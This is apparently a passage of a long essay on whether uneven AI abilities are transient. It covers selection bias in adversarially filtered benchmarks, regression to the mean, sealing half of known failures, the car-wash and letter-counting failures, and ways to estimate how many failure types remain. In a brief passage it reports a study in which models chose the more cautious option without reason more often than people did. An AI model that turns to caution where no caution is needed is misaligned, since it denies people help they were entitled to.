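This reshuffling also makes it risky to judge a whole skill by one famous prompt. Suppose a model fails 30% of the prompts that need a skill, and one of those failures becomes famous. If the next model also fails 30%, but an unrelated 30%, it has a 70% chance of passing the famous prompt even though the skill is as weak as before.

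### Tests that select for failure

Researchers ran into these problems before today's language models existed. When Recht and colleagues built a second version of ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs for testing image recognition, models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower than on the original. One worry was that developers had tuned their models to the original photographs.

Recht and colleagues had tried to make the two sets equally clear by matching how often people accepted a photograph's label. But they had only about ten judgments per photograph, and the pool of new candidates was probably worse on average than the original set, so a high acceptance rate was more likely to be due to luck for a new photograph than for an old one. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, collected 40 fresh judgments for each photograph.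 The acceptance rate was 80.7% for the new set and 85.2% for the old one, although the new set had been 2 points ahead in the earlier judgments. They estimated that the bias from matching on so few judgments explained 8.1 points of an average 11.7-point drop in accuracy, leaving 3.6.

Engstrom and colleagues compare the mistake to flipping coins. Suppose you have one pile of coins that always land heads and another of fair coins. You flip each coin ten times, and from the fair pile you keep only the coins that landed heads every time. You can't tell those coins from the rigged ones by looking at the flips you already have, so you would need to flip them again.

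#### Filtering out what a model can do

Adversarial filtering removes the examples that a chosen model finds easy. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) tests this with 18 models. On MNLI, a benchmark on how the meanings of two sentences relate, most models scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%.

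The filter usually lowered scores most for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter, and most of these fell several places in the rankings. It also kept an unusually large share of examples whose labels people disagreed about. If some of those labels are wrong, a model that gives the right answer will be marked wrong, and the apparent gap may never close.

*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) found the same problems in current models, using multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 38.3% right when it saw the options without the question, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Ovcharov removed the questions that Haiku could often answer this way, which cut its score to 20.4%. But GPT-5.6, which had played no part in the filtering, still got 51.5% of the remaining questions right. Part of GPT-5.6's lead on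 the filtered set comes from removing questions that Haiku could often answer.

Filtering questions with several models can have the same kind of effect, but smaller. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,665 questions about everyday life in Taiwan for *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. They then tested Qwen3.8-27B, which was not one of the seven.

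| | All 2,665 questions | The 1,696 selected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the seven selecting models | 73.2% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72.0% | 59.0% |

Qwen does slightly worse than the seven models on the full set and slightly better on the selected set. Huang and colleagues consider the bias close to zero for models of average ability, and it is small here.

The selection effect was larger in one of the paper's own checks, which selected questions based on six models' mistakes and then tested a seventh model, Llama 3.3 70B. Llama trailed the other six by about 8 points on the full set but by only 1.8 points on the selected questions, even though it had not improved. Within six weeks, however, 22 models on the public leaderboard had passed the highest score in the original group. The best of them scored 91.6%, which is too large a change to be due mainly to the filter.

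#### Real failures that are rare

A model's failures can also be consistent and still give a misleading impression of its skill. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested whether models could spot grammatical errors in 30 languages, using sentences that at least two of five models had misjudged. Scores run from −1 to 1, where 0 is no better than guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.36 on these sentences and 0.94 on a comparison set. GPT-5.4 scored −0.16 and 0.68.

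Much of this difference probably reflects real difficulty, because a sentence that several models get wrong is likely to be hard. These models can usually spot grammatical errors but have trouble with a minority of hard sentences. Burkert and colleagues describe the comparison set as free of adversarial selection, but it contained only sentences that at most one of the five models had got wrong. A random sample would include some harder sentences, so scores on it would probably fall between those on the two sets.

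### Which way does each bias push?

Some selection effects make gaps appear to close faster than they do, which favours the transient view. Others hide gaps that have closed, or make the remaining failures look more typical than they are.

| Practice | Effect on the evidence | View it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Building a test from what one model fails | That model scores too low, so its successor appears to leap ahead | Transient |
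| Judging a skill by one famous prompt | The prompt can close while the skill stays weak | Transient |
| Dating closure by the first score above human level | A lucky score brings the date forward | Transient |
| Paying most attention to low scores | Gaps seem more common than they are | Lasting |
| Forgetting failures once models pass them | Most of the failures people remember are still open | Lasting |
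| Retiring saturated tests | The tests still in use are those on which models do badly | Lasting |
| Testing each model on its own mistakes | Later lists contain harder tasks, so closing seems to slow down | Lasting |

The bias in closure dates comes from picking the best of many noisy scores. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate this bias for SWE-bench Verified, a test with 500 software tasks. They think the top score among 173 entries, a two-way tie at 79.2%, is about 0.9 points too high. The record rose 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. So when a score first passes the human level by a narrow margin, it is weak evidence that the gap has closed. Poetiq's 54.0% on ARC-AGI-2, for example, was only one point above the estimated human average, though later scores near 90% leave no doubt that AI has passed it.

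The same reasoning applies to the floor. If a researcher measures nine skills and picks the one with the lowest score, that score probably reflects a little bad luck as well as weak ability. It will tend to rise on a fresh test, so the floor will seem to have risen.

Selective attention has the opposite effect, making closed gaps easy to overlook. Epoch AI suspects that benchmarks attract more notice when the best models do badly on them. Once models do well, people lose interest or move on to a harder test. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduces a test of expert academic knowledge, reports that scores on recent benchmarks rose quickly from near zero to near perfect. A survey of the tests in use at any moment will leave out many of these successes. Retiring a test also means nobody will notice if a later model starts failing it again.

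Comparing models on their own mistakes creates a less obvious problem. Larger models make fewer mistakes, and on harder tasks, so the comparison confuses the effect of size with the difficulty of the tasks. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), a study of how models respond after an action fails, avoided this by giving every model the same ready-made mistakes. The tasks that the latest model fails will likewise tend to be harder than the ones its predecessor failed, so if these gaps close more slowly, that would not show that progress had slowed.

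### Weak skills that only seem to catch up

Economists have made the same mistake about companies and countries. In 1933 the statistician Harold Hotelling reviewed a book by Horace Secrist that claimed businesses were converging in size. Secrist had grouped companies by their size in the first year and found that the groups' averages drew together. Hotelling replied that the averages would move apart if the same companies were grouped by their size in the last year.

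Friedman found this fallacy in work on economic growth almost sixty years later. Among 16 industrialised countries, those with the lowest productivity in 1950 grew fastest up to 1979, which looked like proof that they were catching up. When Friedman arranged the countries by 1979 productivity instead, the relationship disappeared except for Japan and the United States. He still believed the countries had converged, because the spread among them had fallen, and Hotelling had recommended that test.

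Danny Quah generalized the argument in *Galton's Fallacy and Tests of the Convergence Hypothesis* (1993). He showed that countries that start poorer can grow faster on average even if the distribution of incomes never changes. His more direct methods suggested that countries' incomes were moving apart.

The invented example below applies this to a model's skills. Four skills have a true level of 40 and four have a true level of 60. The model is tested twice on each skill and does not change between the tests. Luck makes each result 10 points too high or too low, and each of the four combinations of luck across the two tests occurs once at each level.

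| Group of skills | Average on the first test | Average on the second test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 30 on the first test (2 skills) | 30 | 40 | +10 |
| Scored 50 on the first test (4 skills) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Scored 70 on the first test (2 skills) | 70 | 60 | −10 |
| Scored 30 on the second test (2 skills) | 40 | 30 | −10 |
| Scored 50 on the second test (4 skills) | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Scored 70 on the second test (2 skills) | 60 | 70 | +10 |

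If we group the skills by their first score, the weak ones appear to catch up. They appear to fall behind if we group by the second score instead, even though the spread is 14.1 on both tests. If every skill had also improved by 20 points, the skills that scored lowest at first would seem to gain 30 points and the highest only 10, and it would be easy to conclude wrongly that weak skills were improving three times as fast.

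Even a falling spread can mislead, because a more precise second test can lower the measured spread without any change in the model. In this example, the true levels have a spread of 10, so a second test with no luck in it would lower the measured spread from 14.1 to 10. Friedman credits the economist Moses Abramovitz with a similar warning, that better data may explain a good part of the fall in the spread of countries' productivity before 1940.

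Regression to the mean can't explain some of the larger gains. Gemini's score for algebra in pictures rose from 12 out of 39 to 38 out of 39, a gain of 67 percentage points, while the typical chance error in the first score is about 7 points. But regression to the mean could easily explain a weak skill gaining 5 or 10 points on a test with a few dozen questions.

### Separating real improvement from luck

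The easiest remedy is to repeat a trial before counting it as a failure. In Cacioli's study, 83 of the 329 changes that appeared in a single run were not reliable. Cacioli estimates that three runs per question would measure differences between questions fairly reliably, at least for small models. If a model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, researchers also need to vary the wording or the details.

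Another remedy is to choose failures with one set of data and measure progress with another. Xu and colleagues tested this by ranking models on half of a benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. Across 14 benchmarks, the top model's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points on average. A list of failures can include a weakness because of the prompt that first revealed it, but new prompts should be used to test whether it has closed.

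New prompts don't remove every effect of selection. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026) kept some families of problems only if Claude Sonnet 5 failed at least two of three trial problems, including at least one by a wide margin. The researchers used new problems for the main test, but they warn that this does not undo the selection of families. A model that fails half of all problems in a family has a 50% chance of failing at least two of three, so some families may have qualified partly by luck.

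Researchers should also rerun the old model when they test the new one. In the example of the 1,000 tasks, suppose a new model solves the 20 hardest with probability 0.98 but is otherwise identical to the old one.

| | Old model, run again | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Solved from the list of single failures | 49% | 73% |
| Solved from the list of five failures in a row | 8% | 92% |
| Solved from all 1,000 tasks | 92.2% | 94.2% |

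The 73% on the first list overstates the improvement, because the old model would have managed 49% by luck. The stricter list makes the real improvement much easier to see. If the old model may become unavailable, researchers can run it several times in advance and keep the results. They can also use Hotelling's check by listing the tasks that the *new* model fails and counting how many of them the old model solved.

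Researchers can use a random sample of tasks to measure how much closing these gaps improves overall performance. The new model has closed nearly every real gap on the list, but its overall success rate has risen by only two percentage points because those gaps were a small share of all tasks. A random sample also includes tasks that the new model handles worse than the old one, which a list of old failures leaves out. But random sampling is an inefficient way to find rare gaps. If there are 20 gaps in every 1,000 tasks, a random sample of 50 would contain one on average, so researchers still need a list of known failures.

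## Do failures close when nobody trains against them?

Repeated runs and fresh prompts can show that a model has improved at something, but not why. The developer may have trained against the failure, or the model may have become better at many things at once. Knowing which happened helps more than knowing how fast the failure closed, since a famous failure is likely to be fixed quickly whether unevenness is transient or lasting. If failures close even when no developer knows about them, general progress is steadily making abilities more even. If only targeted fixes close them, developers have to find and fix each gap, and any they miss will remain.

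The evidence so far is mixed. A few models correctly answered a famous trick question about a car wash before anyone could have trained them on it, but one of them later failed more than half of a set of related questions.

### One ability or many?

Epoch AI offers two explanations for why a single dimension accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well models do at seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only raise that ability, which makes the model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, each of which takes separate work to improve. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things, so developers work on all of them.

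AI has looked both narrow and general at different times. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was superhuman at Go and could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict the next word of web text, yet they overtook specialised programs on many language tasks.

Benchmark scores would look much the same in a contingent world as in a deep one. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent world because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents, and its models did not turn out to be exceptional at advanced mathematics. It calls this weak evidence, since the pattern barely stood out from noise. Developers' heavy spending on specialised training data, such as practice environments for particular industries, might be stronger evidence. But they might also buy that data in a deep world, if practice in one industry helps in others.

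Epoch AI proposes finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data, then checking whether scores on it rise with general capability. In a deep world, they should rise. The test is hard to apply because outsiders don't know what models saw in training, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a model.

*These Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla* (Gault, 2026) describes a September 2026 experiment in which general-purpose models tried to steer a real car around a simple course in a parking lot, with no training data for the task. Only one of the four models, GPT-6 Astra, finished, according to *Впервые нейросети посадили за руль настоящего автомобиля. Доехала только одна* (Hi-News.ru, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol was among those that did not. The result is weak evidence of general improvement. OpenAI had little reason to teach a chatbot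 to drive, but it may have trained Astra on something that happens to help, such as judging distances in photographs, and the experiment used only one course.

Even a deep world could stay jagged. Every skill would improve without targeted work, but some could improve much faster than others.

### Sealing half of the failures

Researchers could avoid having to guess what is unusual by controlling which failures developers get to see:

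1. Collect easy tasks that current models fail repeatedly, and group them by the skill they need.
2. Choose half of the groups at random and publish them. Keep the other half secret.
3. Write sibling tasks for both halves and keep all of these secret.
4. Run the current models on everything again, so that regression to the mean doesn't count as progress.
5. Test later models on all the tasks, with the same harness and the same number of attempts.

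The random choice matters because researchers would otherwise tend to publish the most striking failures, which might be easier or harder to fix than the rest. Choosing whole groups also matters because, if researchers published one counting task and sealed another, training on counting would raise both scores and hide the effect of publication.

Here are some invented results:

| Tasks | Current models | Models a year later | Gain in percentage points |
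|---|---|---|---|
| Published failures | 5% | 85% | 80 |
| Siblings of published failures | 5% | 60% | 55 |
| Sealed failures | 5% | 50% | 45 |
| Siblings of sealed failures | 5% | 50% | 45 |

A method called difference-in-differences compares the two gains. The sealed failures indicate how much the published ones would have improved without publicity, so the effect of publicity is:

(85 − 5) − (50 − 5) = 35 points

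Of the 80-point gain, 45 points (56%) came from general progress and 35 (44%) from publicity. Siblings of published failures gained 10 points more than siblings of sealed ones, so about 10 of the 35 points came from developers improving the underlying skills. The other 25 points apply only to the published tasks themselves. Someone who followed only the published failures would think that gaps almost disappear within a year, but about half of the unpublicised ones remain.

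The share of the gain attributed to general progress depends on the scale, as with other measures of jaggedness. In log-odds, it is 63%. A reliable estimate also requires many tasks. With 100 independent tasks in each half, the 35-point effect has a margin of error of about 12 points, but with ten in each half the margin is 38 points, so the whole effect could be due to chance.

Kelly and colleagues have already built something close to this. Their exam has 136 families of prompts, each made up of a seed question and three variations on its wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). Google DeepMind has published a representative fifth of the prompts and kept the rest private. If later models improve much more on the public prompts than on the private ones, publication will probably be the reason. All 18 models in the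 study came out before the exam did, so there is no trend yet.

The exam falls short of the full experiment because the paper names the skills it covers, so developers can train on those skills without seeing the private prompts. Google DeepMind, which launched the exam, also trains Gemini. But Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that the company is also offering $50,000 in prizes for new tasks that leading models fail. Google DeepMind could run the full experiment by sealing a random half of the new failures it receives.

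### Why a sealed failure might close anyway

Contamination happens when test questions, or close copies of them, get into a model's training data. Sealing a task reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because testing a leading model usually means sending the prompts to the developer's servers through an API, as with the semi-private ARC-AGI tasks. If the developer stores the prompts, they could end up in a later training set, even by accident.

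To detect leaks, testers can divide the sealed tasks into batches and give a new batch to both the old and the new models each year. If the new models do better on last year's batch than on this year's, and the old models don't, some of last year's tasks have probably leaked.

Google DeepMind piloted a more technical remedy in August 2026. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes running proprietary benchmarks in cryptographically secure environments. If such an environment hides the questions from the developer, testers could reuse the same tasks for years.

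Keeping a task secret does not prevent a developer from training on the broad skill it tests. A company that has never seen the picture of the coffee mugs might still buy a million other pictures to train its model to count. If the model then solved the sealed mug task, the calculation above would count the improvement as general progress, even though it came from training on counting.

GPT-4 played chess much better than GPT-3.5, largely because someone at OpenAI had added a great deal of chess data, according to *Jagged Intelligence*, a set of notes on remarks by Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders. The story is second-hand, but if it is right, a researcher who tested both models on a sealed set of chess puzzles would have wrongly credited the improvement to scale.

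The mug task is a success if the question is whether unknown failures go away, because nobody needed to know about that failure. But it is misleading as evidence of whether the world is deep or contingent, and the only good remedy is for developers to disclose what kinds of tasks they train on.

### The car-wash question and its variants

*The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a post that went viral on February 15, 2026. The post showed four chat assistants' answers to whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, but the right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

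Four days later, Wunderlich reported in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 of the 53 models said "walk" on the first attempt. Only five said "drive" ten times out of ten. Claude Opus 4.6 was one of them, while the eight other Claude models got it wrong every time. Gemini 3 Pro was another. It came out in 2025, before the post existed, so nobody could have trained it on the post. Its result is therefore some of the better evidence that general progress can remove a failure.

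The progress was not steady, though. GPT-5 got the question right seven times out of ten, but the newer GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 never did. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an old and cheap model, was right every time. With only two possible answers, a model can also be right for a bad reason. Perplexity's Sonar first answered "drive" on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution, then answered "walk" in all ten reruns.

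The question is also less easy than it looks. Wunderlich had 10,000 people answer it, and only 71.5% said "drive".

Fixes made through the prompt can be fragile. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a reasoning template called STAR got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to answer correctly in all 100 attempts. When the researchers placed the same template inside two longer prompts, like those companies use in products, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 attempts with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

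#### Does the answer change when it should?

Li and colleagues point out that a model could pass the car-wash test by favouring driving. Such a model would also advise driving 50 metres to buy a gift card at the car wash. They therefore wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small edit reverses the right answer, for example by replacing a couch with a lamp, which a person can carry. In July 2026 they tested ten models, four of which Wunderlich had also tested.

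| Model | Car-wash question in February | Similar questions, where an object or vehicle has to be present | All questions with the hidden requirement removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 out of 10 | 100% | 82% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5 out of 10 | 96% | 81% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1 out of 10 | 48% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 out of 10 | 69% | 77% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 never got the famous question right but could answer most of the similar ones, so testing with a single prompt can underestimate a skill as well as overestimate it. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a hidden requirement, but in 19 of the 100 pairs it usually chose the more cautious option both times, even when there was no reason to. All ten models made this mistake more often than people did, in 12% to 39% of answers compared with 10% for people.

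A targeted fix could easily produce the same bias. Li and colleagues found that prompting GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions before answering raised its score on a looser test by 9 points, but on the pairs it made the model slightly worse at telling when a requirement applied. Some of the sibling tasks in the sealed experiment should therefore have the opposite answer to the original task.

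*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* uses questions that are less similar to the original. Its 1,145 tasks hide something impossible among distracting numbers, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or using a lighter 50 metres under water. Claude Opus 4.6 spotted the problem and declined to go along with it in 44.5% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 54.8%, the best result of the 12 models, and GPT-5.5 scored about 4 points higher than GPT-5.4. These gains suggest some general progress, since the tasks were new when the researchers ran the test. But DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 14.4%, lower than the older DeepSeek R1 at 23.8%.

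The scores probably exaggerate the weakness, because the researchers kept only tasks that a strong model had failed. The models could usually state the relevant fact when the researchers asked about it separately, so the failures often came from not applying it to the task.

#### Counting letters

An older famous failure is miscounting the Rs in "strawberry". *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that leading models could count them correctly by November 2025, but still failed when the question was changed slightly. Gemini failed when the researchers misspelled the word with an extra R and added a confusing parenthesis. The researchers also present examples from January 2026 as evidence that developers had trained models on the question itself. They searched for failures, so their examples don't show how common these are, and some of the altered questions may be harder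 for people as well.

*CharBench* (2025) reports success rates, though for models that are now old. Counting a given letter was by far the easiest of its four tasks, and finding the position of a letter's first or last appearance was much harder. Models could therefore learn to answer the famous letter-counting question while remaining poor at closely related ones.

The best current models are more consistent across variants. The top five of the 18 models in Kelly and colleagues' study each solved at least one prompt in every family, and they solved between 80.5% and 92.4% of families every time. For the least consistent model, the share of families solved at least once was 80 percentage points higher than the share solved every time.

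### How holes form in a small model

Sliding puzzles are another standard test. Kaj Sotala included one in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, an essay that tested models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. He is certain that models would manage his tasks easily after training on them, but he worries that all their other training had not prepared them for anything so simple. In the essay, as read on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular), he adds that later success on the same tasks would be "zero evidence" of progress towards AGI, because developers might have fixed those particular failures. His objection is fair for tests that developers can read, but it would not apply to tasks he had kept secret.

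*On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models, including GPT-5-Thinking, on randomly generated 8-puzzles, in which tiles slide around a three-by-three grid. Without tools, the models were poor at keeping track of the board and planning ahead. The exact reason is unclear because nobody outside the companies knows what the models were trained on.

Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities*, avoids this problem by training a small model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, the four-by-four version. The model uses the same kind of architecture as ChatGPT but learns a tiny language of 17 symbols: one for each of the 15 tiles, one for the empty square and a full stop for a finished puzzle. Each training example lists a starting board and then the moves a teaching program made to solve it.

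After a million examples, the model solved 2,998 of 3,000 new puzzles. It could not have memorised the solutions, since there are over ten trillion possible boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from solved, it made a few moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed when the puzzle was already solved and it only had to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

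The model's accuracy fell sharply on easy puzzles because it had trained almost entirely on hard ones. Bhatia picked the starting boards at random, and only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution, so a million boards would contain an average of 0.3 such easy ones.

Yet every time the model solves a puzzle, it reaches a board that is one move from finished and makes that move correctly, but only at the end of a long solution. Like the models that had learned that a slotted spoon can't hold water, it has an ability that it fails to use when the task takes an unfamiliar form.

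The example also shows that general improvement can require far more data than targeted improvement. Someone who knew about the hole could add 1,000 easy boards to the training data. Someone drawing more boards at random would need about three billion to get 1,000 easy ones.

Leading models are trained on far more varied data, which may fill many such gaps by chance. Bhatia's model can't show how many remain, but it makes it plausible that some easy tasks stay difficult for models because those tasks are too rare in the training data, and that random testing would almost never find them.

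### From practice environments to real work

Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, argues that developers can't have AI models practise most jobs the way they practise mathematics. Robotics engineers call the difference between a simulation and the world it imitates the sim-to-real gap. The company Figure taught a robot to walk in simulation, and the skill transferred to a real robot without any changes. Hammering a nail is much harder to learn this way because a hammer shifts in the hand, while a floor stays still. If the simulation gets the friction slightly wrong, the robot may learn a grip that fails in real life.

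Programming and mathematics, like walking, can be simulated well. A programming language follows exact rules, so code that works in a practice environment will generally work elsewhere. Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, provides similarly exact rules for mathematics. Most other office work involves clients, colleagues and the outside world, which nobody can simulate well. Lee therefore doubts the common expectation that AI will massively disrupt other professions in 2027 or 2028.

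This goes further than Toner's point about checking. Even with a perfect way to score a negotiation, a model that practised against simulated clients might learn tactics that real clients would see through. Lee's evidence is mostly the contrast between programming and professions such as law, where AI has changed less, but that contrast could also reflect how slowly organisations adopt new tools. He also has to assume that practice at programming does little for other work, and the deep and contingent worlds differ on exactly this point.

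The sealed experiment could test this if it included office tasks. If Lee is right, sealed failures in code and mathematics should close while those in dealing with people mostly stay open. If both close at similar rates, practice must carry over further than he thinks.

#### Could developers simply cover everything?

The pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) replies in *AI is not a normal technology* that developers don't need skills to carry over. For any task they want to automate, developers can pay enough people to be recorded doing it, then add the recordings to the next training run. The recordings would come from real work, so developers wouldn't need to simulate it.

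Epoch AI takes a similar possibility seriously. It doubts that there is any limit in principle to how much developers can include in training, and expects models to keep improving at most things as long as funding continues. But in a contingent world, developers would get little help from generalisation, so they would have to pay for every improvement on every benchmark. Jaggedness could then fade while investment continued, but stop fading if investment ended.

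If closing a gap took one engineer a week, closing 100,000 gaps would take about 2,000 engineer-years, which a large developer might be able to afford. Knowing what to record may be harder. Bhatia's million solutions were all correct but left out the easiest boards. People who record their work may also leave out whatever seems too obvious to demonstrate, such as taking the car to the car wash.

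## Is it getting harder to find easy tasks that models fail?

Developers can only record people doing a task if someone has noticed that models fail at it. Finding such tasks should take much more effort as models improve if the unevenness in their abilities is transient, but not if it is lasting. Few direct measurements of that effort exist. The best records come from the makers of the ARC-AGI tests, who have moved from puzzles that take people about 30 seconds to games that take about eight minutes. Short tasks that models fail may be running out, although the makers had other reasons for the change.

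### Chollet's test and Legg's test

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, wrote in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". OpenAI's o3 had just beaten average people on ARC-AGI-1, but he did not consider it AGI. Even with a lot of computing power, it failed about 9% of the public puzzles, which people find straightforward.

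ARC Prize repeated the idea in an interview for Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*, calling it an "observational definition" of AGI. The definition also implies that AGI has not arrived as long as anyone can find a problem that people can solve and AI cannot.

In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg describes a two-stage test for AGI. The AI must first pass every task in a suite of perhaps thousands on which researchers know how well people typically do. A team then gets a month or more to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI can't, and may look inside the system for clues. One such task is enough for the AI to fail. If the team finds nothing after a few months, Legg would call the system AGI for most practical purposes. In an earlier interview, Patel's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, he described a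 looser version in which people only had to search "with some effort". He accepted that a weakness nobody could find might still exist.

| | Chollet | Legg |
|---|---|---|
| Who searches | Anyone | A team with full access to the system |
| For how long | No limit | A few months |
| What counts as a find | A task that is easy for ordinary people and hard for AI | Any cognitive task that people can typically do and the AI fails |
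| What counts as passing | Nobody can create such tasks any more | The AI passes the whole suite and the team finds nothing |

No AI can be shown to pass Chollet's test, because one new kind of easy task is enough to make it fail, and someone may always think of one later. Legg's deadline makes passing possible, but the result then depends on the team, since an unimaginative one could miss a weakness that a better one would find quickly.

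Legg's first phase also needs a rule for chance errors. Suppose the suite has 5,000 tasks and a model has a 99.9% chance of solving each. It would make five mistakes on average and get a perfect score less than 1% of the time. By comparison, if 95% of people can solve each task, the average person fails 250 of them.

A team with access to the inside of the system could calculate changes to a photograph that are too small for people to notice but make the model misidentify it. Under Legg's wording, this counts as a failure, but it is poor evidence about how the model handles ordinary photographs, so it would make sense to list such cases separately.

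In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus objects that typical human performance is too low a bar for AGI, and that the field used to aim for something more like the computer in *Star Trek*. The dispute is partly about what "AGI" means, and the AGI Society points out that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted. Typical human performance is the useful bar for measuring jaggedness, because a model's failures are most surprising on tasks that ordinary people can do.

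Legg also co-wrote *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which turns something like his first phase into a procedure. It calls for unpublished tasks and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. It doesn't include an adversarial search, so anyone who wants to run the second phase still has to work out the rules.

### Cost per confirmed failure

A verdict of pass or fail throws away most of what a search could reveal. An AI fails Legg's test whether the team needs an hour or three months to find a weakness. Measuring the cost keeps that information:

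cost per failure = cost of searching and checking ÷ number of distinct failures confirmed

Researchers would have to fix several rules before they start. Here is one possible set:

- A task is easy if 90% of untrained adults succeed within five minutes.
- A model fails a task if it gets it wrong in at least eight of ten attempts, using a stated harness, and also fails most of its sibling tasks.
- Ten people without a background in AI research search for 40 hours each. They can send the model any prompt but can't look inside it.
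- Judges who don't know which model produced a failure decide whether it is new or another example of a known type.

The rule for easiness needs a fairly large panel. If all ten people on a panel solve a task, the true success rate could still be as low as 74%. Requiring at least 27 successes from a panel of 30 works better. This would accept about 94% of tasks that 95% of people can solve, but only about 12% of tasks that 80% can solve. At the fees ARC Prize paid its game testers, 30 people working for five minutes each would cost about $200.

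It is cheaper to run the model first and pay for a panel only when the model fails repeatedly. The invented example below uses this order and omits the small cost of running the model.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Searching (400 hours at $50) | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Tasks the model fails repeatedly | 60 | 20 |
| Human panels (at $200 each) | $12,000 | $4,000 |
| Tasks that people find easy | 40 | 10 |
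| Distinct types of failure | 25 | 5 |
| **Cost per type** | **$1,280** | **$4,800** |

The effort needed to find each type of failure rises almost fourfold. In a real study, some of the increase could come from searchers using up their best ideas, while practice would make failures easier to find. To cancel out both effects, the same people could search the old and new models during the same weeks, in random order and without knowing which is which. They would have to ignore failures others had already published, since many of those would be for the older model.

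The rule for distinct types matters just as much, because someone could turn one failure into fifty by changing the objects in a picture. *ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, treats two of its games as probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Most everyday tasks have no such program, so judges would have to compare the skills involved.

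### What the shape of the discovery curve reveals

The cost of the first few failures can't distinguish a model with few weaknesses from one whose weaknesses are hard to find. For that, researchers need to plot the number of distinct failures against the hours spent searching. If a model has N types of failure, and searchers come across each type at an average rate of r times an hour, the number they should have found after h hours is:

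types found = N × (1 − e^(−rh))

The table compares an older model with two possible successors.

| Hours of searching | Older model (N = 100, r = 0.01) | Fewer failures (N = 25, r = 0.01) | Failures harder to find (N = 100, r = 0.0025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 | 10 | 12 |
| 100 | 63 | 16 | 22 |
| 200 | 86 | 22 | 39 |
| 400 | 98 | 25 | 63 |

After 50 hours of searching, the two successors look almost the same. In both, each type of failure has taken three to four times as long to find as in the older model. But from hour 200 to hour 400, searchers find only three more types of failure in the model that has fewer, compared with 24 in the other. Finding only three would support the transient view much more strongly, because the other model still has all 100 types and its users will keep encountering them, though less often.

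Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the species in a forest, because they never see them all. One of their methods uses the number of species they have seen only once. The higher that number is, the more species they have probably missed.

Suppose searchers record 90 failures, which belong to 45 types. Eighteen types have appeared exactly once and nine exactly twice. The chance that the next failure is of a new type is then about 18 ÷ 90, or 20%, according to a formula that I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's. A formula by the statistician Anne Chao estimates the minimum number of types still missing:

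missing types ≥ (types seen once)² ÷ (2 × types seen twice) = 18² ÷ (2 × 9) = 18

So at least 63 types probably exist. The calculation requires searchers to log repeats, but people who collect AI failures have little reason to do so, since a second example of a known failure isn't newsworthy.

### Estimating the total from two teams

Capture-recapture is another method from ecology. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, researchers catch some, mark them, put them back and later count the marked fish in a second catch. Two teams can apply the method to AI failures by searching independently and comparing their lists.

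Suppose the first team finds 40 types and the second finds 30, with 12 in common. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it found 30% of *all* the types, its own 30 finds are 30% of the total, which must be about 100:

total = 40 × 30 ÷ 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 58 types, so about 42 remain. Because their findings overlap so little, the total could plausibly be from about 65 to 130.

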